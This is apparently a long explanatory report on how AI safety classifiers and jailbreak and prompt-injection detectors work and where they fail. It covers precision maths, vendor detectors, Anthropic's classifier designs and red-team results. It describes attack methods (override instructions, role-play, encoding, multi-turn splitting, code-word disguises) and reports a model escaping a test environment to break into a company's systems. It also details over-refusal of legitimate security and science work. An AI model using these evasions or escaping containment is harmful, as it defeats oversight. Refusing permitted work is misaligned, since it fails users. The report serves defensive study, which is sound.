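As the earlier example of 10,000 messages showed, a good classifier can still raise mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. The share of false alarms grows as harmful prompts get rarer. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and use a filter that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

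| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| All alarms | 10,890 | about 1,400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 8% | about 64% |

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, or precision, is

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Here *π* is 0.001, so the 1% error rate applies to 999 harmless prompts for every harmful one. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only 100 correct alarms a day and leave precision at about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate does far more.

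Benchmarks rarely show this, because many of them contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. On a balanced test, the same filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of about 94. On the million prompts, its F1 would be about 15. Tests containing only harmful prompts are even less informative, since a filter that blocks everything would score 100% on them, as Red Hat points out. Deployers should therefore look for a product's false positive rate, preferably measured on traffic like their own, and work out the precision from their own share of harmful prompts.

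At 8% precision, blocking every flagged prompt turns away about eleven legitimate users for each harmful request it stops. If staff spent a minute reviewing each flag, they would need about 180 hours a day. The deployer could instead send only the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate judge. If the judge cleared 95% of the false alarms, the overall false positive rate would drop from 1% to 0.05%, as in the right-hand column. But it would probably also clear some of the 900 harmful prompts that the first filter caught, and it would not catch the 100 that the first filter missed.

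### What filtering by subject costs legitimate users

False positives fall mostly on people whose everyday requests sound dangerous. One test uses harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard classified only 77.0% of them correctly, compared with 94.8% for Llama Guard 3. Yet WildGuard did better than Llama Guard 3 in Capital One's comparison, so the filter that is more accurate overall may frustrate some users more.

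Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested the Jev filter on both harmful and harmless prompts. A small model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts without the filter and 2.4% with it. But the filter also raised refusals from 1.2% to 10.8% on 250 harmless prompts written to sound unsafe. A version that relied less on the prompt, and checked the reply in 8.1% of cases, answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. Ordinary customers would see fewer refusals, since few of their questions resemble the test prompts. A larger model would probably also refuse more of the harmful prompts by itself, so the filter would make less difference.

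Security staff have complained most loudly in 2026, because their work deals with the subjects that filters are meant to block. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes models that refuse to unpack malicious software or explain an attack to the people defending against it. Its main example dates from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The switch took time, though Bianco doesn't say how much. A refusal of this kind may come from the model's own training as well as from a filter, but the difference matters little to the investigator.

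Bianco argues that attackers face no such penalty, since they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is a strong argument against blocking information available everywhere, but a weaker one against restricting the most capable models. If the restricted model is better at finding security holes, the filter at least makes attackers use a worse one. Bianco replies that downloadable models have closed most of the gap, so the case for strict filters depends on the size of the remaining gap.

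Providers can answer the complaint by giving verified users wider access, since proof of identity can help distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request. Security workers can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for an exemption from some of the company's safeguards.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer, explains why that didn't satisfy its author. Claude had found a security flaw in the engineer's product, but the safeguards stopped it while it was fixing the flaw. The engineer says applicants must supply identity documents, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer used a downloadable model instead.

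Some of these problems are avoidable. A security team can apply before an emergency, and Bianco advises teams to track how often their model refuses and to keep a fallback ready. The loss of data-retention exemptions is harder to work around, particularly for a company that has promised its clients confidentiality.

A bank's fraud investigators need to ask about forged payslips and threatening messages, and the bank already identifies them through their staff logins. Microsoft lets an application specify a filter configuration for each text request, so the bank could give investigators looser thresholds within its own application and keep the stricter ones for the public.

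## How jailbreak detectors recognise an attempt to change the rules

A jailbreak detector scores text much as a content filter does, but it looks for the methods people use to change the rules rather than for forbidden subjects.

### Four methods in users' messages

Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, covers four classes of attack by users. In an attempt to change system rules, the user tells the model to disregard its instructions or to become an assistant that has none. A mock conversation is a single message with invented dialogue that tells the assistant to drop its limits. In role-play, the user gives the model a character without the assistant's restrictions, or treats the model as a person with feelings and opinions. An encoding attack uses a cipher, swapped characters or an unusual style of writing to get round the rules.

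The mock conversation works because the model receives everything as one sequence of text and may treat invented turns as real. The classes also overlap, since the customer who orders a bank's assistant to become a chef is both changing the rules and assigning a role.

### What the detector returns

Prompt Shields returns two yes-or-no values, "detected" for whether it found an attack and "filtered" for whether it blocked the message. If a bank sets the control to annotate rather than block, the chef message should come back as detected but not filtered, and the model will still answer it.

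On AWS, the deployer chooses a filter strength of none, low, medium or high, and separately decides whether the filter blocks a detected message or only reports it. Google Cloud uses a confidence level, and suggests starting attack detection at medium and moving to high if too many harmless messages trigger it.

### Separating the user's text from the deployer's

As the chef example showed, a user's override can read just like the deployer's own instructions. A detector that received the whole prompt as one text might flag the bank's system prompt, and would then block every customer's question. If its developers trained it to allow such instructions, it would miss them when they came from a customer.

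The detector therefore needs to know who wrote each part. Some ways of calling a model keep the parts separate, but InvokeModel, one of AWS's direct calls, can carry the system prompt and the customer's question in a single block of text. The deployer then has to put the labels inside that block. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how:

1. For each request, the bank's software generates a random suffix of up to 20 letters and digits, such as "k7Qx2".
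2. The software puts an opening tag before the customer's text and a closing tag after it. Each tag combines a prefix reserved by AWS with the random suffix.
3. The software also sends the suffix in a separate configuration field, which tells AWS which tags to look for.
4. AWS applies the bank's filters to the text between the tags and skips the rest.

The suffix has to be unpredictable because a customer who knew it could type the closing tag in the middle of a message. AWS would then treat everything after that point as the bank's own text and leave it unchecked. A new suffix for every request makes the tag very hard to guess.

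If a developer leaves the tags out, AWS skips the prompt attack filter but still runs the other filters on the whole prompt, which makes the mistake easy to overlook. A bank that tested its setup with an abusive message would see it blocked and might conclude that every filter was working.

When a programmer tags only part of the prompt, no filter checks the rest. If the programmer tags the customer's question but forgets the letter the customer uploaded, the letter goes unchecked for hate and violence as well as for jailbreaks. The software can tag several passages in one prompt, so it could tag both. AWS suggests not tagging system prompts, search results from trusted sources and earlier turns that the filters have already checked, which saves time and money. The bank's fee schedule is a trusted source, unlike a customer's letter.

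The tags apply only to InvokeModel and its streaming version. Converse, another AWS interface for calling models, has a separate field for marking which parts of a message to check.

### Screening documents

A customer may upload a letter that somebody else wrote. Microsoft therefore has a separate shield for documents, which can scan them when the user supplies them or a tool returns them. The software passes each document to the shield separately and gets a verdict on each, so a bank could discard one suspicious letter and still answer from the others.

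The document shield looks for the same four methods and for six kinds of harmful command: manipulating information, gaining access to systems, stealing or deleting data, making the assistant unusable, committing fraud and spreading malware.

Google Cloud's Model Armor extracts text from PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and checks it for attacks. According to Google Cloud, it skips files larger than 4 MB. It also doesn't screen images inside files, so it would miss an instruction in a screenshot pasted into a Word document.

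Ordinary documents contain many instructions, most of them meant for people. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) tested detectors on 161 harmless documents containing requests, such as one to correct a due date. A detector from the software company deepset flagged all of them, while one from Protect AI flagged about 4%. But Protect AI's detector missed about a fifth of the real attacks Akhi placed inside documents.

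Microsoft also offers a defence called spotlighting, which changes how the model receives a document instead of trying to detect an attack. The service rewrites the document in base-64, a standard code that represents data with 64 letters, digits and symbols. The model can still decode the document, but the text no longer looks like the system prompt or the user's message. According to Microsoft, the model then treats the document as less trustworthy and is less likely to follow commands in it.

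Spotlighting is still a preview feature and is off by default. Base-64 needs four characters for every three bytes of the original, so the document uses more tokens and may exceed the model's input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its reply, which would puzzle a customer who only asked for a summary of a letter. The protection depends on how the model responds to the unusual format, so a bank would still need to check any action the assistant proposes.

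### Attacks spread over several messages

Model Armor cannot check earlier turns, which is a serious gap in jailbreak detection because a user can spread an attempt over several messages. The user might set up a fictional scene in one message, add a character in the next and make the real request in a third. Each message could look harmless by itself, but the model receives all three together.

Google Cloud says that Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it immediately, unless the deployer turns on logging. This protects privacy, but it also leaves Model Armor with no earlier turns to compare with the new one. The deployer's software does have them and could submit the last few turns together as a single text. This would cost more, since Google Cloud charges by the token, and a turn that was wrongly flagged once could be flagged again with every new message.

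A bank using AWS can create the same gap if it follows the suggestion to check only the newest message. Including the history inside the tags would give the filter more context, but would again cost more.

### Texts that are too long to check

Model Armor's attack detection covers up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the limit was 2,000 tokens in May 2025, a few pages of text, then rose to 10,000 that July and to its present level on August 25, 2026. Chat messages will rarely come near this limit, but a long contract might.

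If a text exceeds the limit, the filter still reports a match when it finds an attack. Otherwise, it reports that it skipped the check, rather than that the text is clean. A bank's software has to handle this third result explicitly, because if it blocks only when it receives a match, the unchecked contract will go through to the model. Deployers can also handle long inputs by streaming the text in real time, for which Google Cloud sets no token limit.

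Open detectors often have much shorter limits. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, a free detector released in 2025, accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly a page. Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Overlapping segments are probably safer, because a split in the middle of an instruction can leave two halves that each look harmless.

### Recognising encoded text and decoding it

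A detector can learn to recognise that a string looks like base-64, but it has to decode the string to determine its meaning. Model Armor does not decode base-64, hexadecimal, URL encoding, or ciphertext. The model it protects may well be able to read them, so a customer's encoded instruction can affect the assistant even if the detector cannot interpret it.

Flagging everything that looks encoded is a poor substitute for recognising malicious instructions. Akhi gave Protect AI's detector 100 encoded or disguised prompts, 50 with malicious instructions and 50 with harmless ones. It flagged 49 of the malicious prompts but also 44 of the harmless ones.

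*Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives AWS's reasons for deciding against decoding inputs. Attackers can nest one encoding inside another or mix encoded fragments with normal sentences. Trying every possible decoding on every message would take a lot of computing and produce false alarms on product codes and technical documents, which naturally contain strings that look encoded.

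AWS lets encoded text reach the model and checks the reply. If the model decodes a request and answers in plain English, the filters can judge the answer however the request was encoded. A user could get around this by asking for an encoded answer as well, so the Standard tier of the prompt attack filter blocks such requests. Microsoft also treats a request to talk only in an encoded form as an attack. Neither company has to decode anything to detect these requests, because users normally make them in ordinary language.

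Deployers that don't need encoded text can ban it by defining it as a denied topic. AWS's sample definition exempts web addresses, computer code and conversations about encoding. A bank could probably accept this ban for its customer assistant, but it would be too strict for a software company's support desk.

Checking the reply works best when the harm appears in the reply. If an encoded instruction makes a bank's assistant change a customer's address, the final message may be a polite confirmation that no content filter would flag, so the bank needs to check the tool call.

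### Training a detector when real attacks are rare

Developers of a new detector have few real attacks to train it on, and new ones appear unpredictably after launch. In *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, an October 2026 talk for the security conference organiser SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju outlines a way to deal with both. Developers list the goals an attacker might have and the ways of disguising them, then generate artificial prompts from the combinations. An automated judge checks the labels.

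Once the detector is in use, automated attack tools continually generate new prompts and test them against it. Confirmed misses go into the next round of training, along with legitimate prompts that the detector wrongly blocked. A new version replaces the old one only if it catches at least as many attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit. The process still takes work because many of the apparent failures these tools find are not real.

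Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on a similar mixture, which combined public collections of attacks and harmless text with injections Meta had generated and results from red teaming earlier versions. Meta also changed the training objective to discourage false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. In Meta's own test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 21.2% for the first version.

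More training data doesn't necessarily help if it leaves out a type of attack. Akhi trained a small classifier on 4,212 artificial prompts that included no encoded attacks, attacks split into pieces or prompts in other languages. The classifier scored 100% on a random sample held back from the training material. On a test that included the missing types, its accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% it would have scored by flagging everything. Training on a quarter of the data made no clear difference.

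Akhi then added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data. Accuracy on a test of those two attack types and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But in another test with unfamiliar formats, false alarms on harmless encoded prompts rose from 8% to about 91%. The training data contained no harmless encoded prompts, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack. A developer who adds a new type of attack to the training data therefore also needs to add harmless examples in the same form.

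The cloud companies update their detectors too. Microsoft says it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields as new types of attack appear. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a new detection model in May 2026 that reduced false positives and improved detection. It also lists minor changes in September to address false positives that customers had reported. Deployers who choose the "Stable" version receive upgrades automatically. An upgrade may change which messages the detector blocks even though the confidence setting stays the same, so a bank should rerun its own tests afterwards.

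### Error rates outside the training data

A detector usually does better on prompts that resemble its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on 18 collections of prompts, using a classifier that works from a language model's internal activity. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, a random attack had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless prompt. When Fomin tested the classifier on a collection left out of its training, the chance fell to 91.2%.

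The collections are easy to tell apart, which may be part of the explanation. Another classifier identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some collections contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a detector can score well by learning the style of each collection, which would not help it classify messages from a bank's customers.

Two open detectors, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 and NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, show how much results vary. The models are unrelated despite their similar names. NeuralTrust tested its own model in August 2026. The table also includes results for Prompt Guard 2 from *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026).

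| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta's own jailbreak test | 97.5% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin, jailbreaks | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Biswas, jailbreaks | 99.0% | 16.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Biswas, documents with instructions that change the form of the reply | 30.7% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Biswas, harmless prompts with attack words | No attacks in test | 19.2% |
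| Prompt Guard OSS Small | NeuralTrust, JailbreakBench | 95.7% | No harmless texts in test |
| Prompt Guard OSS Small | NeuralTrust, SPML chatbot prompts | 95.2% | 83.4% |
| Prompt Guard OSS Small | NeuralTrust, harmless prompts with attack words | No attacks in test | 33.9% |

The three jailbreak results for Prompt Guard 2 come from different prompts. Biswas used an unusually low threshold of 0.004, chosen so that the detector would flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection. With the same threshold, the detector caught nearly every jailbreak in another collection but flagged one in six harmless prompts. NeuralTrust also set its threshold for a false positive rate of at most 1% on its own data, and got 83.4% on the harmless chatbot prompts.

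The poor result on documents has a different cause. The planted instructions told the model, for example, to translate its answer or write it in emoji. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. It dropped a label for planted instructions in general because it found the category too broad to be useful. Many of the missed instructions are therefore ones Meta did not intend to detect, but a bank that relied on the detector to screen uploaded letters would still be exposed to them. NeuralTrust states that its model is not meant for documents or whole conversations.

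The harmless prompts with attack words come from a public set of 339, written to include words that are common in attacks. Akhi's examples include a programming question about ignoring blank spaces. A bank customer might write, "Please ignore my last message, I've found my card." Most customers' messages contain no such words, so the detectors should raise fewer false alarms in everyday use than they did on this set. Because false alarms interrupt legitimate work, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for judging detectors at low false positive rates rather than by overall accuracy alone.

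Besides using its own messages to set the threshold, a bank can train an open detector further on prompts from its application, which Meta says improves accuracy and reduces false positives. Since September 2026, Google Cloud has offered a preview of exclusion rules, which let deployers list words and patterns that should not trigger the detector. The bank should keep these rules narrow, because an attacker who learned an excluded phrase could include it in an attack to try to avoid detection. All the catch rates above come from fixed sets of prompts, and Meta warns that attackers may develop new prompts to evade its detector.

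## Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer together

A check on the reply can catch a disguised request that got past the check on the prompt, as AWS's handling of encoded text showed. A classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together has more evidence than either check alone. Anthropic describes how it builds such classifiers in two papers on blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

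### The 2025 design

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a written list of what their classifiers should allow and block. They call the list a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Including permitted content helps limit refusals of harmless questions close to the boundary. A bank could write a similar list that allows explanations of payslip deductions but blocks advice on altering a payslip to deceive a lender.

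The researchers turned the list into training data in several steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote prompts covering the categories on both sides of the list, then wrote answers to them.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software produced variants of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or recasting it as a known type of jailbreak.
4. A model that had descriptions of known jailbreak techniques wrote new attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
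5. The researchers added harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors, to keep false positives down.

When the rules change, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain, without waiting for real conversations to collect and label.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier judges the whole prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and, after every token, updates a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the software stops the answer. The user may already have read the beginning, but this design lets ordinary users read answers as they are generated.

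Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got ten forbidden questions answered. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, although nine included answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that gained points from the automated grader.

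The researchers focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions in a row. By the strictest standard, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, a novice would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time.

The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product. The better-known figures come from a later version with smaller classifiers and a list covering only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The human red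 team, which was the strongest test, attacked the prototype and not this version. With the improved method but the original, broader list, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. Anthropic also says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

### What each classifier missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 design further and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material so that the input classifier found no forbidden question. They could also get the model to answer in disguised terms, so the answer did not look obviously forbidden to the output classifier.

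In the second case, the harm is evident only when the prompt and the answer are read together. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to call forged payslips "birthday cards". A classifier that reads only the answer would find what looks like harmless advice on choosing a font for a birthday card. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, but it had to recognise the attempt before the model had acted on it.

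Disguises often make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that harms the answers even less.

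### One classifier for the whole exchange

Their remedy was to replace both older classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring as the model writes, reading each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. In the birthday card example, it would read the agreement about the code together with the advice about fonts. It can also catch a scattered request once the model starts to put the pieces together in its answer.

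The change needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of model they already used as an input classifier and gave it the answer as well as the prompt. But this model was larger than the old output classifier, so the safeguards cost about 50% more to run.

To compare the designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Red teamers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average.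 Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

Two vulnerabilities is a small number to base a rate on. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so luck could account for the difference. The two designs also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much. The case for the exchange classifier rests partly on this result and partly on its access to information the older classifiers lacked.

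### Making it cheaper with a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute required by using a cascade, in which a lightweight screening classifier reads everything and a more accurate classifier checks only what the first one flags. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the screening threshold can be low. The researchers set it low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming.

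If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

cost = *c* + *e*

where *c* is the price of the screening classifier and *e* is the share of exchanges it escalates. In Anthropic's cascade the screening classifier cost about a third as much as the main one and escalated about 10% of traffic:

cost = 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433

The cascade thus costs about 43% as much as running the main classifier on everything. Screening accounts for 77% of that cost (0.333 / 0.433). Halving the escalation rate would lower the 43% by only 5 points, while halving the price of the screening classifier would lower it by nearly 17.

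In practice, the safeguards used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A newer, more efficient main classifier accounted for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the simple formula predicts.

The saving did not noticeably weaken the defence. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So even when a bounty ends without a universal jailbreak, people with more time, more skill or better tools may still find one.

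### A probe on the model's internal activations

To cut the cost of screening, Cunningham and colleagues used work that the protected model was already doing. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The software normally discards them after use. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

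*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *a* is the list of activations for the current token, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. In the definition of σ, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the escalation rate. The logit is the total *z* = *w* · *a* + *b*. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 means about 88% and a logit of −3 means about 5%.

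The researchers joined the activations from all the model's layers into one list, because probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. They also made two changes to the training.

The first change, smoothing, keeps a single odd token from triggering the probe. During training, the probe's score at each point is the average logit over the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The odd token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives about 4%. In use, the software keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, so it stores only one number between tokens.

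The other change deals with a problem in the labels. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer throughout. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, then continue with dangerous instructions in one and safety advice in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared paragraph, since half of the exchanges containing it are labelled "harmful".

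The researchers therefore weighted the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each position counts in proportion to *e*<sup>*z*</sup>, where *z* is now the smoothed logit, so a position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4 in the same exchange. The probe is barely penalised for giving the opening paragraph of a harmful answer a low score if it gives a high score once the dangerous part begins. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm, which matters because one alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

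The probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small screening classifier and almost as well as the main one, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Like the detector tests described earlier, this test used a fixed set of attacks.

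### Combining classifiers that make different mistakes

The probe was useful for more than screening. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their three classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The two text classifiers' rankings were more alike than the probe's and the main classifier's. The researchers had trained all three on the same kind of examples, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the probe uses activations and the others use text.

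This difference makes the probe useful alongside the main classifier. A weighted average of the two let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat the average of the two text classifiers, which took more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges on which they measured the results, which usually makes a combination look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights did nearly as well.

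Anthropic also argues for using a probe because an attacker can shape the text of an answer more easily than the activations behind it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) gives this some support, reporting a preliminary finding by Anthropic that probes may resist one newer type of attack better than text classifiers do.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the software calls a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

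*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

For example, the probe might give an exchange a logit of 2 (88%) and the text classifier a logit of −3 (5%). The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. In the earlier cascade, the main classifier's output would have replaced the screening score. Here the probe has slightly more than half the weight, so an attacker who fools only the text classifier may still fail. But if the attacker keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, the text classifier never runs.

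The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the combined score flagged 0.05%. The system therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges, which the probe alone would have refused at the same threshold.

### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues compared their rebuilt version of the 2025 design with the three systems that followed it. The compute column counts only the compute used by the safeguards, scaled so that the 2025 design equals 100.

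| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

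The clearest result is the drop in compute. When the probe uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the cascade formula gives compute use of about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier 0.433. The table shows the same eightfold drop, from 27.8 to 3.5. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38 points from the 2025 paper. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system. The measurements also come from different periods. The final system's rate was measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on December 1, 2025, while the system ran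 in the background without blocking anything.

The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system correctly flagged, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged must be lower still.

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the 2025 design's rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, they would have found three or four. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, a system as easy to break as the 2025 design would still have had one or none about 12% of the time. The test is therefore modest evidence that the final system is harder to break, and better evidence that Anthropic made the safeguards need far less compute without making them much weaker.

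A newer attack has since made that result out of date. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the attack evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier in 92–100% of attempts on three Claude models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%.

### Later versions in 2026

Anthropic has kept the design and applied it to other subjects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful hacking. The probe and a language model make the final decision together. Anthropic gave extra weight in training to long agentic tasks, since these could enable widespread abuse.

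Anthropic has published the four levels of use that the hacking classifiers for its Fable 5 model are trained to distinguish. Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses include debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the first two levels and allow the last, but by design they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests.

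Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary then reaches only those requests. The margin was unusually wide when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, because Anthropic considered the underlying model exceptionally capable at hacking and biology. Anthropic widened it further when Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

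Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards. According to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such interruption. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the January paper. Even so, it shows that a low refusal rate for one narrow list of subjects doesn't carry over to a broader list with a wide margin.

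When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, the system sends it to a less capable model instead of simply refusing it. That model can still answer a harmless question but gives an attacker less help. False positives therefore inconvenience users less, which makes a wide margin easier to accept.

Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology by revising the written list. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company described the harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still triggers the classifier.

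The two successors keep the same approach. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that requests are still blocked more often than on Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the public model keeps strong hacking and biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

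### What a deployer can copy

A bank that rents a model can copy most of this design, because its software already has both the prompt and the answer. It can write its own list of permitted and restricted content and use the list to generate training examples. A model that refuses harmful requests may not write examples of fraud, but it should readily write examples for a rule against recommending shares. The bank could also skip the training at first and use a general model to judge each exchange against the list.

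The bank can build a cascade from any two classifiers with different prices. If it screens exchanges with one of the cheap decision models described earlier, at perhaps a fiftieth of the judge's price, and escalates 10% of them, the total would be 0.02 + 0.10, or 12% of the cost of sending everything to the judge. The bank should choose the screen's threshold by running known attacks through it, since anything the screen lets through never reaches the judge.

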